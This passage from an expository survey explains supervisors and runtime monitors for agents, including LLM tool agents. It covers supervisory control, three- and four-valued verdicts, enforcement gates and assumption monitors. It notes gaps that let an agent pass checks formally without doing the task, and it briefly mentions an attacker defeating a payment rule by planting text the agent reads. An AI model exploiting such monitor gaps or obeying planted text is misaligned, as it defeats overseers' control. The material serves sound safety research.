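The agent has gained a safe course of action in each case, although neither the specification nor the supervisor's power over `U` has changed. Banihashemi and colleagues compare one kind of supervisor to a fixed plan and the other to a conditional plan, which branches on sensing results.

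The example does not fully separate the effect of supervision from the effect of online execution. An online agent must know what will remain of its program after its own next action. Without the sensing step, the agent would not know whether `D` or `C | U` remains after `A`, so it would be stuck even without a supervisor.

### Actions that may or may not be controllable

A different example isolates the supervisor's part. Suppose a robot has the program

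`(enter; (deliver | archive)) | wait`

A robot can enter a building and then either deliver a parcel or wander into the archive, which the specification forbids. Once the robot is inside the building, the supervisor can keep it out of the archive only if a remote lock works, and nobody knows whether it does. The online rule alone would still let the robot enter the building, because the robot always knows what remains of its program.

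Banihashemi and colleagues treat an action as uncontrollable unless the agent knows that it is controllable. The supervisor therefore allows the robot only to wait. If the robot first tests the lock and learns that it works, the supervisor can let the robot enter and deliver the parcel.

To state the rule precisely, Banihashemi and colleagues distinguish complete runs from good ones. A run is complete if the agent knows at the end that its program may stop there. It is good if some continuation makes it complete. A specification is online controllable if the following holds for every run `r` and every action `u`:

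- if `r` is a good run of the specification,
- the agent's knowledge base after `r` does not entail `¬Au(u, end[r])`,
- and `r` followed by `u` is a good run of the agent,
- then `r` followed by `u` must also be a good run of the specification.

The second condition expresses the rule about unknown controllability. With this condition, a single supervisor is safe in every world that fits what the agent knows.

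The definition also requires that every sequence of actions the agent can perform online lead to exactly one remaining program. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2016), in *Online Situation-Determined Agents and their Supervision*, call such an agent online situation-determined. They prove that an agent has this property if it knows that its program is situation-determined in the offline sense and always knows what remains of the program after an exogenous event.

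For agents and specifications of this kind, Banihashemi and colleagues define the online maximally permissive supervisor by merging all sets of runs that are online controllable and complete for both programs. Their main theorem establishes five properties:

- The supervisor exists and is unique.
- The supervised agent is still online situation-determined.
- The supervisor is online controllable, so it never relies on blocking an action that may be uncontrollable.
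- It is maximally permissive. If another online controllable specification allows the agent only complete runs that meet the original specification, this supervisor allows all of those runs too.
- It is nonblocking, which means that every run it allows can still become complete.

The last property can lead the supervisor to forbid a harmless query. Suppose the robot's program is to test the lock, enter, and then either deliver the parcel or go to the archive, with no option to wait. If the test shows that the lock is broken, the robot has no safe way to complete its program. The supervisor cannot forbid the report "broken", so it has to forbid the test, even if the lock works and the test would have led to a safe delivery. The programmer can solve the problem by letting the program stop after the report "broken".

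### Supervising one step at a time

The definition lists all the runs that the supervisor allows, and there may be infinitely many. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that there may be no ordinary ConGolog program that produces exactly these runs. They therefore introduced a construct, written `set(E)`, that turns any set of sequences `E` into a program. This is enough for a proof, but a computer cannot store `E` as a list if it is infinite.

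Their alternative is an operator that decides about each action as the agent runs. Banihashemi and colleagues adapted this to online execution. The operator lets the agent perform an action `a` under two conditions:

1. The agent's program and the specification both allow `a` as the next online step.
2. If the agent knows that `a` is controllable, no sequence of possibly uncontrollable actions after `a` can leave it unable to complete its program within the specification. The operator ignores sequences after which the agent could not complete its program even without supervision.

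The second condition does not apply to an action that may be uncontrollable, because the supervisor may be unable to stop it. The operator must account for such an action earlier, when it allows or blocks the last controllable action before it. Both programs must therefore begin with a controllable action. If they don't, the designer can add a dummy action at the start.

Banihashemi and colleagues prove that the operator produces the same complete runs as the maximally permissive supervisor. But it can also lead the agent into a dead end, as they show with the program

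`A | (B; C; (U1 | (U2; D)))`

Here the specification forbids `D`, and `U1` and `U2` are uncontrollable. After `C`, the agent finishes if `U1` happens, but if `U2` happens it would need `D` to finish. The supervisor therefore has to forbid `C`, and the only safe complete run is `A`. But the operator also allows `B`, because the next action after `B` is `C`, which is controllable. Once the agent has done `B`, the operator forbids `C`, so the agent cannot finish even though it has broken no rule.

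The published formula for the second condition is weaker than the version given here. It requires only that the specification, taken by itself, allow the uncontrollable sequence and some way to finish. Read literally, the formula would allow `C`, because the specification permits `U2` and does not require `D` afterwards. Both the paper's analysis of the example and its theorem about complete runs need the stronger condition.

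To avoid dead ends, Banihashemi and colleagues add a lookahead search. If the agent knows that an action is controllable, the search allows it only if the supervised program has a complete run that continues from that action. It accepts any other action that is part of a good run of the agent, since the supervisor may be unable to prevent it. In the example, the search finds no safe complete run that begins with `B`, so it allows only `A`.

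They call this a weak online search. It could fail on an arbitrary specification, because an uncontrollable action might lead to a point where the specification allows no way to finish. But the search produces exactly the same runs, complete or not, as the maximally permissive supervisor when it is applied to the operator's output, which is always online controllable. The agent can therefore follow this supervisor without anyone writing it down in advance.

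### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only runs that the agent can complete. Banihashemi and colleagues assume, like De Giacomo and colleagues before them, that the agent never takes an action that prevents it from finishing its program. Suppose going to the archive leaves the robot stuck there. Entering and then going to the archive is then not a good run, so the definition of controllability does not cover it. The supervisor would let the robot enter, even if the lock is broken. If the robot does not plan ahead, it may then do what the specification forbids.

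De Giacomo and colleagues suggest a remedy for agents that act without looking ahead. The designer treats every point of a run as a legal end, so every run is good and the supervisor must account for all of them. The supervisor then prevents the robot from entering unless the lock works. However, the designer can no longer guarantee that the agent will finish its actual task, because stopping halfway counts as completion.

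The online definitions are also metatheoretic. They describe from outside the language what a knowledge base entails, and the knowledge base changes at every step, so no single theory in the situation calculus contains the whole supervisor. Banihashemi and colleagues note that extending the language to represent knowledge would change this. Without that extension, a designer cannot determine what the supervisor will allow by giving an ordinary theorem prover one set of axioms. A separate program has to update the knowledge base, call a prover at each step and search through possible continuations. In first-order logic, neither the individual proof attempts nor the search is guaranteed to end.

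If there are only finitely many objects, Banihashemi and colleagues expect that designers can adapt the algorithms for finite automata to compute the whole supervisor in advance. They think supervisors should also be computable for bounded action theories, for which verification is decidable, but they do not give an algorithm. The paper contains no implementation or experiments, so it is unknown how long the search would take for a realistic agent. The paper also excludes adversarial events, which reactive synthesis can handle.

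The supervisor needs the agent's program and a correct theory of its actions. Runtime monitors can work without a model of the agent, but they cannot look ahead in the same way.

### Supervisors that miss events

In Banihashemi and colleagues' theory, the agent observes every event, though it may not know every fact. Classical supervisory control also covers supervisors that cannot see some events. Such a supervisor must make the same decision after any two runs that look the same to it. This is called control under partial observation, and the University of Toronto's *Wonham Publications* (2022) lists a 2018 paper on it.

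When a supervisor cannot observe everything that happens, there may be no single most permissive safe supervisor. Suppose a machine has a hatch and must not start while the hatch is open. The supervisor can keep the hatch locked and can disable the start button, but it cannot see whether anyone has opened the hatch. One safe supervisor keeps the hatch locked and allows the machine to start. Another allows people to open the hatch and disables the start button. Neither is more permissive than the other, because each allows something that the other forbids. Merging them does not work, because the merged supervisor would have to allow a start only when the hatch is closed, which it cannot observe.

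The uniqueness theorem for online agents avoids this problem because the agent sees the full sequence of actions and events, so two runs look the same to it only if they are the same sequence. The agent may still not know which world it is in, but online controllability requires safety in every world it could be in. Most robots see only the effects of events, so they do not meet the theorem's requirement that the agent see the full sequence. The designer of such a robot may have to choose between several supervisors, for example by deciding whether opening the hatch matters more than running the machine.

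### Supervising at a higher level

Searching through every continuation at every step quickly becomes too much work if the agent's actions are small. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018), in *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, therefore use two models of the same agent. The high-level model contains a few abstract actions, and a refinement mapping gives a low-level program for each. This way of linking two action theories comes from *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories*, by the same authors.

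One example is an express shipment from a warehouse to a café. From the first junction, one road leads to a place without delays, and from there either of two roads leads to the café. Another road from the junction leads to a place where bad weather or road maintenance may delay the shipment. Delays are uncontrollable, and the specification forbids them for express shipments. The high-level model replaces roads with routes, the two causes of delay with a single `delay` event, and unloading and getting a signature with a single `deliver` action.

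A low-level supervisor would have to follow both roads from the junction to discover that one of them may lead to a delay. The high-level supervisor reaches the same conclusion from one abstract route, which it then forbids. The low-level search then only has to find ways to carry out the remaining high-level actions, one at a time. For the last part of the journey, it finds both roads to the café and lets the agent choose.

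Banihashemi and colleagues prove that this method allows exactly the same complete runs as a supervisor computed directly from the low-level model. The proof requires controllability to match at the two levels. Suppose a high-level model treats "buy a ticket" and "have the payment declined" as two controllable actions. At the low level, both begin by submitting the payment, and the bank then decides whether to accept it. A high-level supervisor could allow the purchase and forbid the declined payment, but a low-level supervisor can only allow both or prevent both. The theorem excludes such models with an assumption called local controllability, which the designer has to check.

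The method was developed for agents with complete information. It still works with incomplete information at the high level if the high-level supervisor is the same in every model, like a plan that succeeds whatever the facts are. Banihashemi and colleagues left extending the method to agents that learn online for future work.

### Keeping two models in agreement as the agent learns

When an agent learns, its high-level and low-level theories can stop agreeing. The hierarchical method relies on a sound abstraction, meaning that every model of the low-level theory has a matching model of the high-level theory. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance show in *Abstraction of Agents Executing Online and their Abilities in the Situation Calculus* that a sound abstraction can become unsound when an event occurs.

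Suppose the high-level theory contains an event "confirmation arrives", which is possible only if the flight has a seat. At the low level, this event consists of a test for a seat followed by an incoming message, but the message can also arrive when the flight is full. When the message arrives, the high-level knowledge base gains the fact that there is a seat, but the low-level knowledge base does not. Some low-level models in which the flight is full therefore remain, and no high-level model matches them any more. A supervisor that relied on the high-level theory might now allow an action whose safety does not follow from the low-level theory.

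The abstraction remains sound if, whenever the agent has carried out a sequence of high-level actions, its low-level knowledge base entails that it has done so. In the example, the designer can achieve this by adding a low-level event that confirms the seat and can occur only if a seat exists. Both knowledge bases then gain the same fact.

Banihashemi and colleagues also use this result to refine strategies. At the high level, their travel planner asks whether the customer can get an upgrade, then books a business seat if so and an economy seat if not. At the low level, an upgrade may come from air miles or from a promotion, so the planner asks about both. In three of the four combinations of answers it selects and pays for a business seat, and in the fourth an economy seat. The planner can work out these details one high-level step at a time, after it has received the earlier answers.

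Under seven assumptions, every high-level strategy that is certain to succeed has a low-level refinement that is also certain to succeed. Two of the assumptions are that the agent and its environment take turns and that the agent can always finish a high-level action it has started, whatever the environment does. The theorem covers only strategies of bounded length. It also concerns what an agent can achieve, whereas a supervisor has to control everything the agent might do.

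A designer also needs to start with a sound abstraction. In *Agent Abstraction via Forgetting in the Situation Calculus*, Luo, Liu and colleagues point out that the original framework did not explain how to construct one from a low-level theory and a mapping. They connect this problem to forgetting, a logical operation that removes chosen symbols from a theory while preserving what the theory entails about the rest.

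## What can a runtime monitor conclude from an unfinished run?

A supervisor needs the agent's program and a theory of its actions, but the designer may have neither if the agent runs on a neural network or belongs to another company. Runtime verification needs only a rule and a trace, the finite record of events so far. A runtime monitor reads the trace as it grows and reports whether the rule holds, is violated or is undecided.

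*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) compares runtime monitoring with model checking. A model checker has to show that every run the system can produce satisfies the property, while a monitor checks only one run. That is a far easier problem for most logics, and the monitor never has to build the system's possible states. An agent that learns is easier to check with a monitor because a proof in advance has to cover every answer the airline might give, while the monitor only has to read the answer it gave.

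A monitor's result applies only to the run it observed. The travel agent might follow a rule on a day when every flight has seats, then break it when a flight is full. In this respect, monitoring is as incomplete as testing. When a finite model returns to an earlier state, a model checker can conclude that the system could repeat the same loop forever. Bauer and colleagues point out that a monitor can't conclude this from a repeated state in a trace, because a trace usually records only some of the system's variables and the others may have changed.

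### Three verdicts

Linear temporal logic describes infinite runs, but a trace is finite. Bauer and colleagues therefore judge a trace by its infinite continuations:

- The property is satisfied if it is true of every continuation.
- It is violated if it is false of every continuation.
- Otherwise it is undecided.

The monitor has no model of the agent, so the continuations it considers include sequences of events that the agent would never produce. If a child must not get muddy and has just gone into a wet garden, the monitor's verdict is still "undecided", even if this child always gets muddy there. A supervisor with a model of the child would already have acted.

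In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart state two requirements for verdicts. Impartiality means that a monitor gives no final verdict while some continuation of the run could still overturn it. Anticipation means that the monitor gives the final verdict as soon as no continuation could overturn it. A monitor with only two verdicts cannot be impartial, because it has to choose one of them while the outcome is still open.

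Anticipation matters when rules interact. Suppose an agent must eventually record every refund in the accounts, but must not write to the accounts after they close. If the accounts close while a refund is unrecorded, the agent can no longer follow both rules, so an anticipatory monitor for the two rules combined reports a violation then. Two separate monitors would report nothing at that point, because each rule can still be satisfied on its own.

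### Two rules on one trace

Suppose an agent handles complaints for a shop and has to follow two rules:

- **No refund without earlier approval.** No refund may happen until an approval does. This uses the weaker "until", which does not require an approval ever to come.
- **Every request is eventually answered.** Formally, this is `G(request → F answer)`, where `G` means "always" and `F` means "eventually".

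The table shows the verdicts after each of six events. The last column uses four verdicts instead of three.

| Event | Refund rule | Request rule, three verdicts | Request rule, four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Undecided | Undecided | Presumably violated |
| 2. Answer | Undecided | Undecided | Presumably satisfied |
| 3. Request | Undecided | Undecided | Presumably violated |
| 4. Refund | Violated | Undecided | Presumably violated |
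| 5. Approval | Violated | Undecided | Presumably violated |
| 6. Answer | Violated | Undecided | Presumably satisfied |

The approval comes too late to satisfy the refund rule because the refund came first, and no later event can change that order. If the approval had come first, the rule would have been satisfied for good, and the monitor could have stopped checking it.

With three verdicts, the request rule is always undecided, because after any trace the agent might answer every request from then on, or a customer might make a request that the agent never answers. The verdict is therefore the same whether or not a customer is waiting. Bauer and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because such rules are common in practice. In their 2008 report, they split "undecided" into "presumably satisfied", for a trace that would satisfy the property if it ended now, and "presumably violated", for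 one that would not. These verdicts depend only on the trace so far and not on the probability of later events, so after event 6 the rule is presumably satisfied even if another request is almost certain to arrive within a minute.

The fourth verdict also separates the two kinds of "until". With three verdicts, both versions of the refund rule give the same result on every trace, because both are satisfied if an approval comes first and violated if a refund comes first. With four verdicts, while neither event has happened, the weaker version is presumably satisfied and the ordinary one is presumably violated because the approval is still missing.

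Many runs end, such as the handling of an insurance claim. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) study monitors for such business processes. They judge a trace by its finite continuations and call the verdicts permanent or temporary. A temporary verdict becomes final when the run ends. The shop's agent has violated the request rule if it finishes after event 5, but has satisfied the rule if it finishes after event 6.

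They also let designers write rules about the verdicts. For example, a rule might require a manager to review the payment if the refund rule is permanently violated. The monitor then still has a rule to check after event 4.

### From a formula to an automaton

For runs that end, a designer can turn the formula into a finite automaton whose states record what the formula still requires. The method splits temporal formulas into present and future parts, as Hofmann and Claßen's synthesis algorithm does. An "eventually" that is not yet true needs a next step, whereas an "always" restricts the next step only if there is one. A run may therefore end when only "always" requirements remain, but not when an "eventually" is still open. For the request rule, the construction works as follows:

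1. At the start, the only requirement is the rule itself, so the run may end.
2. A request adds the requirement `F answer`, so the run may not end. Further requests add nothing new.
3. An answer meets this requirement and returns the automaton to its first state.

Other events leave the state unchanged, so two states are enough. The refund rule needs three states, one for each case: an approval came first, a refund came first, or neither has happened. To assign the verdicts, the designer checks which states the automaton can still reach from each state.

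| State | May the run end here? | Can later events change this? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request waiting | Yes | Yes | Temporarily satisfied |
| Request waiting | No | Yes | Temporarily violated |
| No approval or refund yet | Yes | Yes | Temporarily satisfied |
| Approval came first | Yes | No | Permanently satisfied |
| Refund came first | No | No | Permanently violated |

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this kind of labelling is correct. Their translation first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several next states for an event. A standard method then makes it deterministic.

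For infinite runs, Bauer and colleagues build one automaton for the property and another for its negation, and mark the states in each from which some infinite run is still acceptable. The monitor feeds every event to both automata. If the automaton for the property can no longer reach a marked state, the property is violated. If the automaton for the negation can no longer reach one, the property is satisfied. Until one of these happens, the result is undecided. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends this construction to systems whose events have no single fixed order.

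In the worst case, the size of the monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. To see how large monitors are in practice, Bauer and colleagues built monitors for formulas from a published survey of software specifications. For the 54 formulas on which a finite trace can give a verdict, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula.

The construction depends only on what a formula means, but some monitors follow the formula's syntax and look for a trace that explains the violation step by step. Bauer and colleagues give the example "always (`p` or eventually false)", which means the same as "always `p`" because "false" is never true. A trace in which `p` fails therefore violates both formulas. But a syntactic monitor never reports the violation of the longer one, because it would have to wait forever to confirm that "false" never becomes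 true.

### Properties that no finite trace can decide

Suppose an agent must keep checking for new instructions forever, a property written `GF check`. However long it has run, it might still stop checking for good or keep checking forever, so no finite trace can settle whether the property holds. Bauer and colleagues call a trace ugly if no continuation of it can lead to a final verdict, and a property monitorable if it has no ugly traces. Of the 97 usable formulas from the survey, there were 43 on which a monitor could never reach a verdict (a later passage in the paper gives 44).

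If we assume that the run ends, `GF check` becomes decidable, but its meaning changes. On a finite run, it requires only that the last event be a check, so an agent can satisfy it by ignoring its instructions all day and checking them once just before shutting down.

Safety properties are always monitorable, because every violation shows up after finitely many events. So are properties whose satisfaction always shows up after finitely many events, such as "the agent eventually delivers the parcel". Bauer and colleagues show that some other properties are monitorable too. For example, a rule might require a robot to stay in the hall or the corridor until it reaches the office, or else to stay in the hall forever. Reaching the office satisfies the rule and entering the kitchen first violates it, so a verdict is always possible. But a robot that stays in the hall forever satisfies the rule,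 while one that stays in the corridor forever violates it, and the monitor reports "undecided" forever in both cases. So a run that never produces a violation verdict may still have violated a monitorable property, which can't happen with a safety property.

A 24-hour deadline for each answer makes the request rule a safety property, so the monitor can report violations. It can never report that the rule is permanently satisfied, because another request may always arrive. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) classifies such rules as monitorable for violation but not for satisfaction.

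### What a monitor can enforce

So far the monitor only reports, but it can also enforce some rules if it can stop the agent before an action takes effect. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, credit Fred Schneider (2000) with the result that a monitor can enforce a safety property by halting the run at the first action that would violate it. For example, the monitor could halt the shop's agent before event 4, preventing the unapproved refund.

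Halting doesn't help with the request rule. No single event violates it, and halting the agent while a customer is waiting would guarantee that the customer never gets an answer. Xiao and colleagues' monitor blocks an action only if it would make a violation permanent, so an agent can pass every check and still fail if the session ends with a request open. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, the checks during the run agree with the final evaluation if the assumptions about the environment hold.

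Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Suppose again that the agent must record every refund in the accounts, and that it usually pays first and records the refund afterwards. Payment alone is not a permanent violation, so a monitor that can only halt the agent does not intervene. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the agent makes the entry, then release both. If the agent never makes the entry, the monitor never releases the payment. Alternatively, the monitor could let the payment through and insert the entry itself.

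Editing has limits when other people are involved. The monitor can delay the agent's payment, but it cannot hold back a customer's request that has already arrived. Nor can it hold back a query whose result the agent needs for its next step, because the agent would wait for an answer to a query that has not been sent. The monitor can insert an action only if it has a suitable one available. An automatic "we have received your message" may count as an answer under the formal rule without helping the customer.

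When a monitor blocks an action, its designer must also decide whether the trace should include the attempt. Suppose the agent tries to pay a refund without approval, the monitor blocks it, and the agent then gets the approval and tries again. If the trace includes attempts, the first one permanently violates the rule, and a monitor that blocks every violation will also block the second payment. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes this monitor from a gate that checks each new action against the effects that have occurred. The gate rejects the first payment and allows the second. Resetting the monitor after every rejection is a poor substitute because it could erase the record of an approval or its withdrawal.

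Ferrando proves that such a gate keeps the completed effects within a safety property under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate checks and releases actions one at a time.
3. It rejects every action that would violate the property.
4. A rejection or a failure of the monitor really does block the action.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If an agent with €100 left to spend submits two €80 payments at the same moment, each is within the limit when checked separately, but together they exceed it.

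### From what an agent knows to what a trace shows

Many requirements for an agent that learns are about its knowledge, such as "never act on an unchecked fact". A monitor without the agent's theory can't check what the agent knows, so the designer has to turn the requirement into a rule about events. In this example, each action that relies on a fact must come after a sensing event on the same object, with no event in between that could have changed the fact.

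For the travel agent, let `yes(f)` be the airline's report that flight `f` has a seat, and let `change(f)` be any event that could use up a seat on it. The rule is then

`G ∀f (book(f) → previous (¬change(f) since yes(f)))`

"`φ` since `ψ`" is the counterpart of "until" for the past. It holds if `ψ` was true at some point and `φ` has been true at every point after it. "Previous" moves the test back by one step, because the booking may itself use up the last seat. A few short traces show how the rule works:

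| Trace | Verdict on the last event |
|---|---|
| `yes(1)`, `book(1)` | Allowed |
| `yes(1)`, `book(2)` | Violation, because the agent checked a different flight |
| `yes(1)`, `sellout(1)`, `book(1)` | Violation, because the answer is out of date |
| `yes(1)`, `sellout(2)`, `book(1)` | Allowed, because the change concerns another flight |

The designer can use the successor state axiom for `Seats` to work out which events belong in `change`. If `change` lists all of them and the airline's answer is correct, there was a seat when the answer came, and no event since then has removed it. The theory and the sensing results therefore entail that there is a seat at the time of booking, so any agent that follows the trace rule also meets the knowledge requirement.

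But an agent can know a fact that it has never sensed directly, like the airport passenger who infers gate B from a negative reading for gate A. If a trace rule requires a positive reading for gate B, the monitor would report a violation when the passenger goes there. The designer can add "a negative reading for gate A" as an alternative, but has to find such inferences in advance.

The trace also has to contain enough information. Ferrando calls a monitor's view of the events sufficient for a property if any two traces that look the same in that view have the same correct verdict. If they don't, no monitor with this view can give the correct verdict on both. A view that omits flight numbers is insufficient because the first two traces in the table would look identical. A view that records the query but not the airline's answer is also insufficient. A monitor could reject all doubtful bookings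 to be safe, but it would also reject legitimate ones.

The sensing event must come from a source that the agent cannot invent. As Ferrando points out, a language model's statement that someone has approved an action is no evidence of approval. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examine a related problem with payments in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. If a rule accepts any earlier mention of a payee, an attacker can easily defeat it by planting a line in a text that the agent reads. They solve this by tying the payee to the lookup that produced it.

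Even a trace with no false entries may omit a change. Another customer can buy the last seat without the monitor receiving a `sellout` event, and the rule would still allow the booking. If such changes are common, the designer can require the check to be recent, for example no more than five minutes old. This doesn't prove the fact is still true, but it limits how long a change can go unnoticed.

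### Rules about particular objects and time limits

The refund rule in its first form has a serious gap. One approval satisfies it for good, so the agent could get approval for order 17 and then refund every other order too. A separate automaton for each order would close the gap, but the designer can't list all future orders. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) solves both problems. "First-order" means that its formulas can refer to all objects of a kind, and "metric" means that its temporal operators can have time limits. The improved rule is

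`G ∀o (refund(o) → once[0,24h] approved(o))`

which means that for every refund, someone must have approved the same order within the previous 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues use similar limits for agents that control devices, including a maximum number of actions within six hours.

MonPoly, a monitoring tool for this logic, processes a sequence of timestamped database states one at a time (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, 2017). To check the refund rule, it keeps a table of recent approvals. At each step, it adds new approvals, deletes those older than 24 hours, and looks for refunds without a matching approval.

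| Hour | Event | Approvals in the table afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `approved(17)` | 17 | – |
| 5 | `approved(18)` | 17, 18 | – |
| 20 | `refund(17)` | 17, 18 | Allowed |
| 26 | `refund(17)` | 18 | Violation, because the approval is 26 hours old |
| 28 | `refund(18)` | 18 | Allowed, because the approval is 23 hours old |

The method comes from *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008). It gives each temporal part of a formula its own table, which reduces the rest of the formula to an ordinary database query. This works only if all the tables are finite. For example, the list of orders with a refund but no approval is finite, but the list of all orders without approval is infinite if there are infinitely many possible order numbers. The paper also describes a version that uses automata to represent infinite tables.

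The logic allows future operators only with a time limit. To check that the agent answers each request within 24 hours, the monitor stores the open requests and gives its verdict when an answer arrives or the deadline passes. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) traces the approach to an earlier method by Jan Chomicki, which covered only past operators. It also notes that Chomicki's logic is undecidable. For such a logic, no algorithm can always determine whether a trace has a continuation that satisfies the formula, so a monitor can't always report a violation as soon as it becomes inevitable.

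A rule can set a time limit by counting events instead of hours, as in "an approval among the last six events". Removing irrelevant events from the trace before it reaches the monitor then changes what the rule means. Ferrando points out that this can make an old approval look recent. Timestamps avoid the problem if the trace records them.

These more precise rules require more memory. A finite automaton needs the same amount however long the run lasts, but MonPoly's tables grow with the data. If a shop approves 1,000 refunds a day, each for a different order, the 24-hour rule needs about 1,000 entries at a time. Without the time limit, the monitor could never delete an approval, and after a year it would have 365,000. Basin and colleagues prove that, under an additional restriction, the memory grows at most polynomially with the amount of data in the trace. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for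 Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) measured MonPoly's peak memory for one rule on simulated event logs at between 20 and 165 MB.

Small changes to a time limit can also affect how much memory the monitor needs. If the agent has to answer within 24 hours and one answer covers all open requests, the monitor needs to store only the time of the oldest open request. But if an answer also has to come at least one hour after the request, it can settle older requests while leaving newer ones open, so the monitor has to remember the time of each open request. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* notes that no fixed amount of memory is enough for such rules in general, unless there is a limit on how many events can occur in a given period.

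## How can a monitor tell that the assumptions behind a proof have failed?

A monitor can check the environment as well as the agent. Most advance proofs have the form

`A → G`

where `A` is an assumption about the environment and `G` is what the proof guarantees. The travel agent's proof, for example, used an axiom under which nobody else buys or returns tickets while the agent is at work. Under that axiom, a seat that was free when the airline answered is still free when the agent books. If another customer buys the last seat in between, the proof is still valid logic, but it no longer covers this run. A monitor that receives the `sellout` event can report this before the agent tries to book.

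The guarantee can still hold when the assumption fails, since `A → G` is true whenever `A` is false, whether or not `G` holds. If the other customer buys one ticket and leaves several seats free, the assumption is false but the booking still works. The monitor's alarm means only that the proof no longer ensures `G`, so the agent needs another safeguard.

### One description for the proof and the monitor

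If an engineer writes the assumption once for the verifier and again for the monitor, the two versions may differ. The monitor could then report no violation even though the assumption used in the proof is false. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* by generating both the verifier's environment and the monitor from a single formal description.

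One example is an agent that controls a car's speed. It receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, a model checker has to consider all 2⁴ = 16 combinations after each of the agent's actions. The engineer can save work by excluding unlikely combinations, such as a driver pressing both pedals at once. But if the program crashes in that case, the model checker will miss the error, and the program will crash when a driver does press both pedals.

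Ferrando and colleagues write their assumptions as a trace expression, which describes the permitted sequences of events. The events are the agent's actions and the changes in its beliefs about the four facts. A translator turns the expression into an environment for the model checker, which runs the agent's actual program against it. During the real run, the monitor updates the expression after every event, much as a finite automaton changes state, and reports a violation if the expression does not permit the event.

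The proof relied on the assumptions that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. The property to verify was that, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually either believe this again or be braking.

| Environment for the model checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, no assumptions | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
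| Generated, no assumptions | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| Generated, with both assumptions | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The original program brakes in unsafe conditions even if the driver is accelerating, so it has the property with or without the assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that the car never overrides the driver. The changed program has the property only under the assumptions, because without them a driver could keep accelerating in unsafe conditions and prevent the car from ever braking. In a motorway simulator, the researchers could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor reported the violation as soon as they accelerated.

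The report identified the event that broke the assumption, but it did not prevent the crash. During testing, developers can add the missing case to the description and verify the program again. For a system already in use, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or a failsafe system. A human would not help in this example, because the driver is the one accelerating. They also point out that some violations are harmless, as pressing both pedals may well be, but their monitor doesn't distinguish these from dangerous ones.

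Ferrando and colleagues had not yet proved that the generated environment matches the trace expression. This matters because their published formula for generating the combinations, read literally, requires exactly one of two mutually exclusive facts to be true, so the model checker would never cover the case where the driver touches neither pedal. The monitor accepts that case, so it would not report that the car was in an unverified situation.

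The monitor also relies on the agent's beliefs. If a faulty sensor reports that it is safe to accelerate when it isn't, the event looks normal to both the agent and the monitor. A later paper, *Toward a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, adds a simpler language for writing the assumptions and a second case study, a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

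### From a proof about physics to a check on readings

Many assumptions about a robot or a vehicle concern quantities that change continuously, such as speed or distance. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method that derives monitors for such systems from models that somebody has already proved safe. Their running example is a water tank whose level `x` must stay between 0 and a maximum `m`. A controller measures the level and sets the flow `f`, which is negative when water drains out. At most `ε` seconds later, it measures again. The model allows the controller to choose any flow with

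`−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε`

because even if this flow continues for the full `ε` seconds, it adds no more than `m − x`. The physical part of the model is a differential equation under which the level changes at the rate `f`. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the level is safe at the start, it is safe after every run of this model. But a real tank may leak, and the real controller may run software that differs from the model.

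A monitor could simply check whether the level is above `m`, but then it would report an overflow only after it had happened. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model can explain each change, meaning that some run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones. Answering this question directly during the run would be slow, because it involves a program with open choices and a differential equation. A theorem prover therefore converts it beforehand into plain arithmetic. For the tank, the result is

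`−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε`

where `x` is the previous level, `x⁺` is the current one, `f⁺` is the flow between them and `t⁺` is the time that has passed. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the controller has to act every 2 seconds, and the previous level was 9 litres. The highest permitted flow is then (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 litres per second.

| Flow (litres per second) | Seconds passed | New level (litres) | Can the model explain it? |
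|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1 | 9.8 | No, the flow is too high |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.6 | No, the controller acted a second late |
| 0.2 | 2 | 9.9 | No, the level should be 9.4, so extra water is coming in |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.6 | No, the level should be 10, so the tank may be leaking |

The level is within its limits in every row, so a monitor that checked only for overflow would have found nothing wrong.

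The prover can automatically derive such conditions if the model has no loops within its main loop and its differential equations have solutions of a suitable form. Checking the finished formula during the run takes time proportional to the formula's length. Mitsch and Platzer's case studies also include a train control system and a robot.

### What the theorem guarantees

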